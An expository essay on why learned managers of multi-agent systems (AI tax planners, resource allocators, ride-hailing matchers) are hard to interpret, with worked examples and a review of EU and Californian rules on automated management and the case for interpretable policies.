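# Interpreting learned managers of multi-agent systems

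## What a learned manager is and why its policy is hard to read

A learned manager is a computer program that steers other decision-makers and learned how to do so through training, without anyone writing its rules. It may set tax rates in a simulated economy, divide a common fund among people, or send drivers to passengers. The decision-makers it steers, called managed agents, can be simulated learners, people, or programs that run on language models. They still make their own choices, but the manager changes what they are allowed to do, what they gain by it, what they receive, or which job they get.

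An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the function from what it observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. For example, "stop at a red light" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering angles. A reward is a number that scores what happened after an action. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Engineers define the reward and training adjusts the network's weights, so nobody writes the policy itself.

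A manager is an agent in this sense, except that its actions, called interventions, alter the situation of other agents. Researchers in different fields call the manager a governance, a social planner, a principal, a mechanism or an orchestrator. "Mechanism" also has an older meaning in economics, a map from the joint actions of all agents to what each of them gets. In those terms, training a manager is a way to fill in part of the map.

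### Four kinds of intervention

The bluntest thing a manager can do is forbid actions. *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues) starts from a stock market where trading algorithms place most of the orders. A regulator would like to rule out flash crashes and still leave traders room for their own strategies, so the manager forbids some of each algorithm's actions and allows the rest. Fines, the obvious alternative, work only on agents that are sensitive to them, and a platform that hosts unknown programs doesn't know how sensitive they are. Prohibitions work regardless if all actions travel as messages through the platform, because the platform can refuse to pass on the forbidden ones.

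Other managers leave every action available and change the rewards. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, the manager sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) describes the manager's network as having a separate output for each bracket, which gives probabilities over a fixed list of rates. The network receives data on trades but not on how skilled each agent is. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, used a planning agent that gives bonuses and penalties to learners in smaller games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperation. The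 planning agent chooses its bonuses by calculating how they would change the learners' next parameter update.

A manager can also allocate resources. In an online game by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, four people live off a common pool of 200 units. Each round the manager decides how much every player receives. The players return as much of it as they like and keep the rest, and whatever they return grows by 40 per cent on its way back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200. If the pool runs dry, the game is over. The manager's reward in training was the total that all players kept. (The cover story told participants that the pool was a field of flowers and that a "manager" controlled it.)

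Assigning tasks is the kind of intervention most people have encountered, perhaps without knowing it. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a neural network that estimates how valuable it is for a driver to be at a certain place at a certain time. The company's matching system then nudges drivers towards trips that end in high-value places, in over 400 cities by Uber's own count. The network learns a value function, which estimates future reward, and the policy is how the matching system uses those estimates. This distinction matters little to someone who wants to understand why a driver got one trip and not another. Orchestrators, which split a job among language-model agents and combine their results, also assign tasks.

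### A formal model

Oesterle and colleagues precisely describe such an arrangement, which they call a governed multi-agent system. They wrote the description for prohibitions, but it can be extended to the other interventions by replacing the list of allowed actions with a tax schedule, a set of allocations or a set of tasks.

The model has a set S of states of the world, a set O of possible observations, and a finite set A of actions. A transition function δ gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and the actions of all the agents. Each agent i has an observation function σ_i, which picks out the part of the state that reaches the agent, and a reward function of its own. The manager's policy is a function

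π_G : S × O → non-empty subsets of A

so it takes the full state of the world and one agent's observation and returns the set of actions that this agent may choose from. The set is never empty, which means that an agent always has something to do. The agent's own policy π_i takes its observation and the allowed set and returns probabilities over actions, with zero for everything forbidden. The manager has no access to π_i. Oesterle and colleagues treat the agents as black boxes, whose goals and strategies show only in what they do.

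Suppose two crews fish the same bay, and each can land 1, 2 or 3 tonnes a day. One time step runs as follows.

1. The world is in a state s, say a stock of 20 tonnes, and each crew receives its observation, perhaps only what it can tell from its own harbour.
2. The manager's policy takes the state and the first crew's observation and returns a set of allowed catches, then does the same for the other crew. Today both get {1, 2}.
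3. Each crew picks from its set by its own policy. Both pick 2.
4. The transition function produces the next state. Four tonnes leave the bay, four grow back, and the stock is at 20 again. The crews receive their rewards, and the manager receives a number between 0 and 1 that scores the system as a whole.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the manager's policy, and the crews may adjust theirs.

Oesterle and colleagues call the share of actions that the manager forbids the degree of restriction, which is one in three here. The manager always allows the same actions to two agents with the same observation at the same moment, which the researchers count as fairness.

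So much for the bookkeeping. What makes the manager difficult to understand is the world that it acts on. That world is not δ, since the manager lands no fish. It is a different transition function,

δ′(s, B) = δ(s, π(σ(s), B))

where B stands for the allowed sets of all the agents. From the inside out: the state gives the agents their observations, the agents' policies turn observations and allowed sets into actions, and only then does the world move. The managed agents' policies sit in the middle of the manager's environment.

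The manager gets no description of δ′. Its training algorithm tries restrictions, records what follows, and strengthens whatever scored well. The same weights therefore encode regularities in how crews behave and in how fish breed, without anything in training to separate them. If the crews always take as much as they are allowed, a ban on taking 3 tonnes protects the stock, so training on those crews favors the ban. If the manager had trained on crews that stop at 2 tonnes anyway, the ban would not have improved its score. The policy therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the crews.

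The same thing happened with people in the shared-pool game. Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games, trained neural networks to imitate the players, and then trained the manager against the imitations. The trained manager excluded players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and made them a more generous offer when they came back. Its offers were more closely related to what players gave back in the same round than to what they had given back before, so the researchers infer that it was encouraging players to give back as well as responding to what they had done. This works only if people respond to a generous offer by giving more back. The imitations evidently did, and the real players behaved much like them. Yet the manager's files contain a list of inputs, a reward and a great many numbers, with no description of this strategy.

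The size of a manager's policy can also make it hard to read. In the largest game on which Oesterle and colleagues tested their manager, with 20 agents and 10 actions, there are 10²⁰ possible states, and the manager chooses from 1,023 non-empty sets of allowed actions for each agent. That policy is too large to print as a table. The shared-pool manager also has a memory, so its offers depend on the history of the game as well as the present round.

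A learned manager's individual interventions can be easy to read even when the reasons for them are unclear. The tax manager outputs a list of rates, which anyone can read off a chart. On average it taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins the most and the brackets on either side the least, a schedule that is neither progressive nor regressive. When a strip of water divided the simulated land, a manager trained to maximise equality times productivity taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than small incomes if the two most skilled agents lived in the rich half, and at higher rates if they did not. Zheng and colleagues write that the complexity of these economies rules out an intuitive explanation of the schedules, and they take the differences between the schedules as evidence that the method adapts. They may well be right, but they are judging the schedules by their results, and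 someone could defend a bad schedule that happened to score well in the same way.

### Rule, aim and effect

"Understanding" a manager can mean knowing its rule, its aim or the effects of its interventions, and people often switch between these meanings. The rule is the manager's policy, stated as which intervention follows which situation. The aim is the objective the policy actually serves, which may differ from the reward the engineers trained it on, for instance because training stopped at a policy that scores well for the wrong reason. The effect of an intervention is the change it causes in the agents' behaviour or outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it.

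The bay example shows how loosely these are connected. Let the stock regrow by 4 tonnes a day, and let the price of fish, in thousands per tonne, be 8 minus the day's total catch in tonnes. Suppose we know the manager's rule completely, and it forbids each crew from landing 3 tonnes on any day. The effect of the ban still depends on the crews.

| How each crew behaves | Total catch without the ban | Total catch with the ban | Effect of the ban |
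|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most it may | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Takes 2 whatever the rules | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Takes 1 if left alone, but treats a limit as a quota to fill | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The catch under the ban is 4 tonnes in every row, so we cannot distinguish these cases using records from a bay where the ban has always applied, however long those records are.

The manager's aim also can't be inferred from its rule. With the crews that land as much as they are allowed, a manager that aims for the largest catch that leaves the stock intact will ban landings of 3 tonnes, because 4 tonnes in total grow back. A manager that aims to maximize the crews' total revenue, as a cartel would, will impose the same ban. It cuts the total catch from 6 tonnes, which sell for 2 thousand each and bring in 12 thousand, to 4 tonnes, which sell for 4 thousand each and bring in 16 thousand, more than any other total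 would.

Knowing the aim does not help much either. The conservation aim is served equally well if one crew may land up to 3 tonnes and the other only 1, which the formal model permits as long as the crews' observations differ. Someone who knew the aim for certain would still not know whether each crew would lose a third of its catch or one crew would lose two thirds. A measured effect of −2 on the total catch fits both rules and both aims. In statistical terms, the aim is not identifiable from records of this ban and its effect on the total, because no amount of such data would determine it uniquely.

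A trained manager's policy may also fail to reveal its objective. Zheng and colleagues trained their tax manager on two different objectives: the agents' average utility, with more weight for the poor, and equality multiplied by productivity. The two tax schedules were similar in an economy with four agents but differed in one with ten. Someone reading a four-agent schedule would have had little basis for guessing which objective produced it, even though the two objectives reflect quite different ideas of a good society.

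In the shared-pool game, Koster and colleagues trained the manager on total gain alone. Among the games that lasted to the final round under this manager, those with a larger total gain were also more equal (a correlation of −0.5 between total gain and inequality). Someone who saw only these results could easily mistake equality for one of the manager's aims.

They also studied the rule itself, in part with a counterfactual probe, which changes one input to the manager, holds the rest fixed, and records how the manager's intervention changes. Using simulated players, they gave the manager false readings of the pool. It punished more when the pool seemed low and shared more equally when it seemed full. Even after such tests, they wrote that the policy "remains hard to understand or explain", and they turned to a surrogate, a simple rule constructed to behave like the trained manager. Fidelity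 is how closely a surrogate or an explanation matches what the manager does in stated situations. Probes and surrogates provide evidence about the rule, but they don't establish its purpose or its effects on people.

### The agents in between

Like all deep networks, a learned manager is hard to interpret. It is even harder to interpret because its interventions affect the result through the agents it manages.

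An intervention on one agent can affect another. In the four-agent version of the tax economy, only the most skilled agent earned enough to fall into the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. Yet when the rate in that bracket went up, the incomes of the two least skilled agents went down. Zheng and colleagues found that the skilled agent, facing a higher tax on houses, bought less wood and stone, so prices and trade volume fell, and the agents who lived by selling those materials earned less. Someone reading the tax schedule one bracket at a time would have missed this effect.

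Standard economic tools don't capture the path either. Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal income tax, the best known, needs one number for how strongly incomes respond to tax rates, and it assumes that people respond independently of one another. An ordinary regression on the simulated data put that number at about 0.87, but the formula gave the best results with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the agents' effects on each other. They could follow the path in a world of four agents where every trade was recorded, but doing so in a real market would be far harder.

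The agents also adapt. High earners in the tax economy learned to bunch their income into some years and earn little in others, so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets and they paid less tax than they would have on a steady income. This changed the effect of the tax schedule, though the schedule itself stayed the same. In the formal model, the manager's environment δ′ stays the same over time if and only if every agent's policy does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in training, where the manager and the agents each face a problem that shifts whenever the other side learns. Zheng and colleagues made training workable by first exposing the agents to random taxes and letting the manager start to optimise only later. The final schedule therefore depends partly on the order of events in training, which the finished weights do not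 record.

People adapt too. When Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row with a later version of their manager, the players' total gain grew from the first game to the third. Under a simple rule that paid each player in proportion to what they had returned, it shrank. Measuring only the first game would therefore have understated the gain in the third game under the manager and overstated it under the simple rule. In some of Baumann's games, the learners kept cooperating after he switched the planning agent off, while in others cooperation needed continued intervention. Where cooperation lasted, comparing behavior just before and after the switch-off would wrongly suggest that the planning agent had never had an effect.

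The manager itself may also keep changing. In the system of Oesterle and colleagues, the manager has no separate training phase and has to keep learning for as long as it runs, because the agents do too. Uber retrains its value network every week on trips that the previous version helped to bring about, and the matching system automatically relies on the network less when its estimates get worse. An explanation of last month's matching therefore describes an earlier version of the network. Lyft went further by using what *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* calls the first documented ride-matching algorithm that learns and improves in real time. The benefits were considerable, but according to Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), the people involved "don't always know what's going on". A manager that learns in use obscures both its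 own effects and those of changes other people make. Sébastien Martin, who helped to build Lyft's system, gives the example of a pricing team that runs its own experiment. The team needs everything else to stay constant, but the matching algorithm is changing things at the same time, so nobody can be sure what the pricing data mean.

### Explaining the agents is a different job

Most research on interpretability in multi-agent learning is about the managed agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in the field. The open problems they describe concern single agents, groups of agents and the training process, but not an agent that governs the others.

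Existing work answers questions about teams. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, makes each agent's decision pass through concepts that people can read, such as where a teammate is facing, and then tampers with one concept at a time. If the team's performance collapses, its members were coordinating. An agent was idling while the others worked if tampering with its concepts about itself hardly matters. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) scores how much each agent and each group of agents contributes in a combat game. At the start of one battle, the highest individual score goes to the agent that lures four enemies away, and the highest pair score goes to the two agents that meanwhile finish off a fifth. Both methods explain well what each agent did for the team. A manager is outside the team, and interpreting it requires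 explaining why the agents had these options in the first place.

Some of the tools for explaining trained agents should also work on a learned manager, though less well. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) sorts these tools into methods that find the inputs behind a decision, methods that trace behaviour back to training, and methods that summarise a whole policy. It notes that the input-based methods typically explain only single steps and that the summaries do not scale to large groups of agents. Both limits apply to a manager. For example, the shared-pool manager tends to exclude a player for a few rounds and then make a generous offer. An explanation of any one round would miss this pattern and make the manager look either harsh or lavish.

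In the formal model, a perfect explanation of the managed agents would supply π, which is one part of the manager's environment δ′. Predicting the effects of an intervention requires π, but π does not contain π_G, the policy that picks the interventions. Fewer studies examine π_G itself. Koster and colleagues did some of this work, and *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines π_G in networks, where every member is also a small pool for its neighbours and the manager can influence cooperation only through what it allocates.

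## Why governance needs to know how the manager behaves

A learned manager governs other agents, and somebody has to govern the manager. What people need to know about the manager depends on their position. A driver whose app has stopped offering her trips needs to know the part of the rule that applies to her, for instance that the system skips drivers who decline too many offers. Without it, she can't tell what to change or object that the system has a fact wrong. Knowing that the system works well on average doesn't help her, because her complaint concerns one case.

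The operator, the company that runs the manager, mostly needs to predict how the manager will behave. The company's engineers know how it has performed in training and since, but they have to decide whether to leave it on when a festival doubles demand or a competitor hires away half the drivers. Good results with the agents that the manager trained on may not carry over to other agents.

A regulator needs to know whether the manager treats some groups worse than others without good reason, whether it exploits the people it manages, and whether it serves an aim the operator has not declared. Exploitation can be hard to see in any single intervention. In Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), workers from several countries describe spending 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay, and some report that bonuses and ratings pushed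 them to accept unsafe jobs. A worker can refuse any one bonus, but the harm comes from what a long series of offers leads people to do. The waiting may improve the platform's results, since customers get faster service when many drivers are idle. This testimony can't separate the effect of an algorithm from that of low pay, but it shows what a regulator would want to look for.

### Two managers with the same total

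Suppose ten drivers work for a platform that receives 80 trip requests a day. Each driver can complete ten trips a day and earns 10 euros per trip, so eight drivers are enough and two go without work. Engineers have trained two managers for this platform, both to maximise the drivers' total earnings.

When there is too little work for everyone, the rotating manager leaves out the two drivers who have gone longest without a day off. The excluding manager skips every driver who accepted fewer than 80 of their last 100 offers. Two drivers fell below that line, one because his phone was broken and the other because she can't drive at night. They now receive no offers, so their last 100 offers never change, and they are excluded permanently even though nobody decided to ban them for life.

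| | Rotating manager | Excluding manager |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed per day | 80 | 80 |
| Drivers with work on any one day | 8 | 8 |
| Total earnings over 30 days | €24,000 | €24,000 |
| Each of eight drivers over 30 days | €2,400 | €3,000 |
| Each of the other two over 30 days | €2,400 | €0 |

If welfare is the sum of earnings, the two managers are equally good, so training on that sum favors neither. The network's random starting weights may determine which one the engineers get. A daily measure of inequality would not distinguish them, because on any one day both managers give eight drivers 100 euros each and two drivers nothing. The difference is visible only when the same drivers are followed over several days.

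The engineers would have discovered the problem in this case if they had measured each driver's monthly earnings. But those figures would show only that two drivers earned nothing. The two might have moved away or found other jobs, and the figures wouldn't show whether they could come back. Someone also has to choose the measure and the period before knowing what the manager does. An observer who watched Koster and colleagues' shared-pool manager for a single round, for example, could not have told its temporary exclusions from permanent ones.

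The difference between the two managers also matters to the operator. On a day with 100 requests, the rotating manager can use all ten drivers and serve every customer. The excluding manager still skips two drivers and turns away 20 customers. Records from days with 80 requests don't show this difference.

A driver who can't work at night may well have small children at home. If most such drivers are women, the acceptance threshold disadvantages women even though the manager never receives anyone's sex as an input. The threat of permanent exclusion also gives the other eight drivers a strong reason to accept long trips for the same 10 euros, which might benefit the platform. The regulator can't tell from the total whether this pressure is an accident or the manager's real aim.

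### The laws and their dates

Two European Union laws and one Californian law now deal with automated managers of people. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers work people do through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees. The EU's AI Act, also of 2024, covers AI systems in general and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its text.

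| Law | Account of the rule | Human review | Managers of software agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Yes: main parameters, their relative importance, and reasons for decisions | Yes, and a person must take the gravest decisions | No |
| AI Act | In part: the main elements of a single decision | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Only in high-risk uses |
| California's SB 947 | No: notice, and a description of the employee's own data | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | No |

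In December 2026 most workers can't yet rely on any of this. The member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Lithuania was the fourth to do so by the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The European Commission can take the late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay with a different directive.

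The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, delayed the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will not apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use unless the design of those systems changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a manager that keeps learning. Uber's weekly retraining, for example, changes its network's weights but arguably not the system's design. California's law starts on 1 July 2027.

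### Who has to explain the rule

The directive goes furthest. Under its Article 9, a platform must tell workers in plain written language which kinds of data and which main parameters its system takes into account, their relative importance, and how a worker's own behaviour influences the decisions. It must also list its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers receive this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Their representatives receive a detailed version before the platform starts to use the system.

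Article 11 adds a right to an explanation of any individual decision that the system took or supported. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The article leaves out people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, which may exclude some self-employed workers. In the example, the platform would have to disclose the acceptance rate and tell the two drivers that it was why they got no trips. The driver with the broken phone would then have grounds to contest the decision.

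These duties suit a rule that a person wrote better than one that a network learned. Ranking parameters by importance presupposes that each parameter's importance stays about the same across situations. For the shared-pool manager, the importance of what a player had given back depended on how full the pool seemed, so any single ranking would be an average over situations. The directive also doesn't specify how closely the list must match the manager's behavior, so a platform could publish a tidy list that matches it poorly. The platform might prefer a vague list for fear that workers would game a more exact one. Even an accurate list would not reveal the trap in the excluding manager's rule. A driver who reads that her acceptance rate is very important will conclude that she should raise it, but under that rule she can't.

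Another gap is that Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the aim of their monitoring systems but not of their decision-making systems. Under Article 21, courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential evidence, but what the platform has on file for a learned manager may not include its aim in a form that a judge could read.

The AI Act offers less. Article 86, as adopted in 2024, gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the organisation using the system owes this explanation even if a human took the final decision. A driver could learn from it why she received no trips last week, but not what the manager does in general. The right is also limited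 in scope, since Annex III, as adopted, covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The excluding manager is covered because it uses acceptance rates, but a system that always picks the nearest car may not be.

On paper, this right has existed since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part. A worker who invokes the right before December 2027 will probably be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

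Under California's law, an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee must tell the employee so in writing. On request, it must also supply "a meaningful, objective description of the employee's own data" that the system used. The law doesn't require the employer to explain the rule the system used to get from that data to the decision.

An earlier bill of the same name was broader. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it covered job assignments and independent contractors and required notice before use. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). His objection was reasonable, because people soon stop reading a notice that comes with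 everything. Unfortunately, the narrower law leaves out job assignments, where a learned manager has most of its influence. Legislators also removed the protections for gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The two drivers in the example would get little protection from this law even if they were employees, because the platform never formally disciplined or dismissed them.

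### What human review can catch

All three laws require a person to be involved. Under Article 10 of the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Californian employers must have a person corroborate the system's output before they act on it, and may not use output that the person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The AI Act, as adopted, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee those systems.

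A reviewer can do much of this without understanding the manager. In California, the reviewer can corroborate a decision with personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. That should catch plain errors, such as a system mixing up two employees. But suppose a reviewer checks whether a driver accepted fewer than 80 of her last 100 offers and finds that she did. The reviewer then confirms the decision, although nobody has examined the rule behind it.

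A reviewer may also never see a permanent exclusion. The excluding manager shuts two drivers out through hundreds of separate decisions to offer a trip to someone else, and none of these decisions looks serious enough to need a signature. The two drivers could argue that the decisions together do as much harm as a suspension, but only if they knew they were being excluded.

Another part of Article 10 looks more promising. It requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their systems' decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and to involve the workers' representatives. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must take the necessary steps, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. Since the evaluation covers many workers, it could well reveal two drivers who haven't had a trip in months. But the platform evaluates itself, unlike in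 outsiders' audits of ride-hailing platforms. A network updated as often as Uber's would also go through about a hundred versions between evaluations.

### Managers that steer only software

The directive covers work by individuals, and SB 947, the Californian law, covers systems that materially affect natural persons, so both assume the manager is managing people. The AI Act is broader because its definition of an AI system includes systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments" (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A manager of software agents fits this definition.

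Whether the Act imposes any substantial duty depends on what the agents do. An orchestrator whose language-model agents assess loan applications is in a high-risk field. An applicant could ask for an explanation of the decision on her loan, but she would have no right to know how the orchestrator divided the work or which agent's findings it ignored. An orchestrator that serves as a safety component of a power grid is also high-risk, but Article 86 exempts such components from the right to explanation. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted, does not include stock trading, so it would not cover a manager that bars trading algorithms from some actions, which is the opening example from Oesterle and colleagues.

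Even when a manager directs only trading algorithms, which have no livelihood to lose and no decision to contest, its operator has to predict its behaviour, and that behaviour can harm people outside the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) observes that other surveys of AI risk deal primarily with individual systems. It sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and names seven contributing factors, including information asymmetries, network effects and emergent agency. One of its case studies is algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations. The scheme has no separate category for opaque coordinators, although they could be involved in any of the three kinds of failure.

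Collusion shows why that matters. In the fishing example, the same ban served conservation and a cartel equally well. Similarly, a manager of pricing programs for petrol stations might forbid every price below a certain level, perhaps because training rewarded it for a stable market. Drivers would then pay more, although no program had coordinated with any other. *Colosseum* (2026) examines how to audit cooperative multi-agent systems for collusion. In the petrol example, an auditor who examined only the pricing programs would find each one setting the best price it was allowed to. To find the cause of the high prices, the auditor would have to examine the manager.

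## The case for managers whose rules can be read from the start

A manager would be much easier to audit if people could read its rule. Some researchers therefore argue that for consequential uses, such as assigning work or benefits, engineers should train the manager only within a class of policies that people can read. The policy could be a short list of if-then rules or a formula with a few weights. Training would still choose the rules or weights, but anyone could read the result without a second program to explain it.

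### Why a later explanation may be wrong

Rudin (2018) made the classic case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form the designers have restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the field. For example, they might require that the output never falls when a certain input rises.

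Her main argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". Such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the black box. If it gave the same answer in every case, nobody would need the black box, so as long as people do, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a driver who reads it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

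An imitation of a model can match nearly all of its outputs and still be misleading about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. A regulator who wanted to know whether a manager uses workers' sex would face the same problem if she had only an imitation of that manager.

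Engineers often accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires a black box, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities such as ages and counts. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can quickly check whether the court applied these rules correctly, and can object that the first one applies only to men.

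She had a similar experience while working to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, because that exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The Platform Work Directive, the AI Act and California's law are less strict, since they leave the operator free to use a black box.

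Her evidence comes from prediction, though. The three-rule model scores one person at a time, but a manager's interventions change what many agents do next, and a policy that handles this may need to be more complicated. Researchers have run some experiments to test whether readable managers can work, using taxes, pandemic measures and traffic lights.

### A readable tax schedule from an unreadable network

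The tax manager of Zheng and colleagues is partly readable, since people can read what it decides but not how. Training has two levels. The agents learn to earn the most they can for the least work, while the manager learns to set taxes that make the whole economy better off. To keep training stable, the researchers introduced the difficulties one at a time.

1. The agents first train without taxes. Work costs them little at the start and more later on, because beginners who bear the full cost of every failed attempt learn to do nothing.
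2. Taxes begin, with a cap of 10 per cent on every rate that the researchers gradually lift. The manager picks rates almost at random, so the agents learn how to respond to many different schedules.
3. The manager starts to optimise. Its reward at each step is the change in social welfare, and each agent's reward is the change in its own utility. Both sides keep learning until the end of training.

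Each year the manager's network sets tax rates for seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The same schedule applies to every agent, and each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, so anyone who has the schedule can calculate what an agent owes. For example, if the rates in the lowest four brackets are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, an agent that earns 100 coins pays 10 per cent on the first 9 coins, 20 per cent on the next 30, 30 per cent on the next 45, and 40 per cent on the last 16, a total of 26.8 coins.

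Even if a government published each year's tax schedule in full, its citizens could not work out the next year's rates. The network calculates them from every agent's stock of coins, wood and stone, the state of the market, the current rates, and what each agent earned last year. It also has a memory, so events from earlier years can affect the result.

The single schedule can also be tailored to particular agents, even though it applies to all of them. The network receives each agent's identity along with its income, and in the four-agent economy the rate for the bracket from 204 to 510 coins in practice applied to only one agent. The schedule doesn't show whether the network would have set the same rate for a different agent with that income.

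Zheng and colleagues first tried the manager in a simple economy that meets the assumptions of Saez's tax formula, where it produced nearly the same tax schedule as the formula. In the economy with trade and house-building, it did better than the formula on both measures of welfare.

| Gain over Saez's formula | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards the poor | 8% | 2% |
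| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

It also outperformed an economy without taxes and a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, though in one simulated land its lead over the federal schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant. Saez's formula and the federal schedule are both readable, so this result counts against the case for readable managers, but only weakly. The researchers tuned only one number in Saez's formula to suit this economy and nothing in the federal schedule, and they didn't test a readable rule with trained weights. They listed policies that people can explain among the tasks for future research.

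### A pandemic policy with weights

Three of the same researchers built such a policy in a study from the same month, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), which simulated the United States during COVID-19. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strict their public health measures are, from 1 to 10. The federal government, as the manager, pays residents between 0 and 55 dollars a day, which softens the economic damage of strict measures and so makes states more willing to adopt them. States can change course at most once every 28 days and the federal government once every 90, because the researchers wanted policies that a real government might accept.

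Every policy in the study is log-linear. For a state i, the probability of choosing strictness level j is

P(j) = exp(Σₖ oₖ Wₖⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / Z

The term oₖ is the k-th thing the state observes, such as its number of infected people. Wₖⱼ is the weight connecting this observation to level j, and all states share these weights. The term bᵢⱼ is state i's own leaning towards level j, and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to 1.

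The weights have a precise meaning, which comes out when we compare two levels, j and m. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

P(j) / P(m) = exp(Σₖ oₖ (Wₖⱼ − Wₖₘ) + bᵢⱼ − bᵢₘ)

Raising observation k by one unit multiplies the odds of level j over level m by exp(Wₖⱼ − Wₖₘ). Suppose the weight of infections is 0.5 for level 8 and −0.2 for level 3. One more unit of infections then multiplies the odds of level 8 over level 3 by exp(0.7), or about 2, whatever the unemployment rate and the number of people vaccinated.

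People can read the formula because each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. A log-linear policy therefore can't let the effect of one input depend on another, as the shared-pool manager did, unless someone adds an input for the combination. But a ranking of the inputs by importance, of the kind the Platform Work Directive requires, would hold in every situation.

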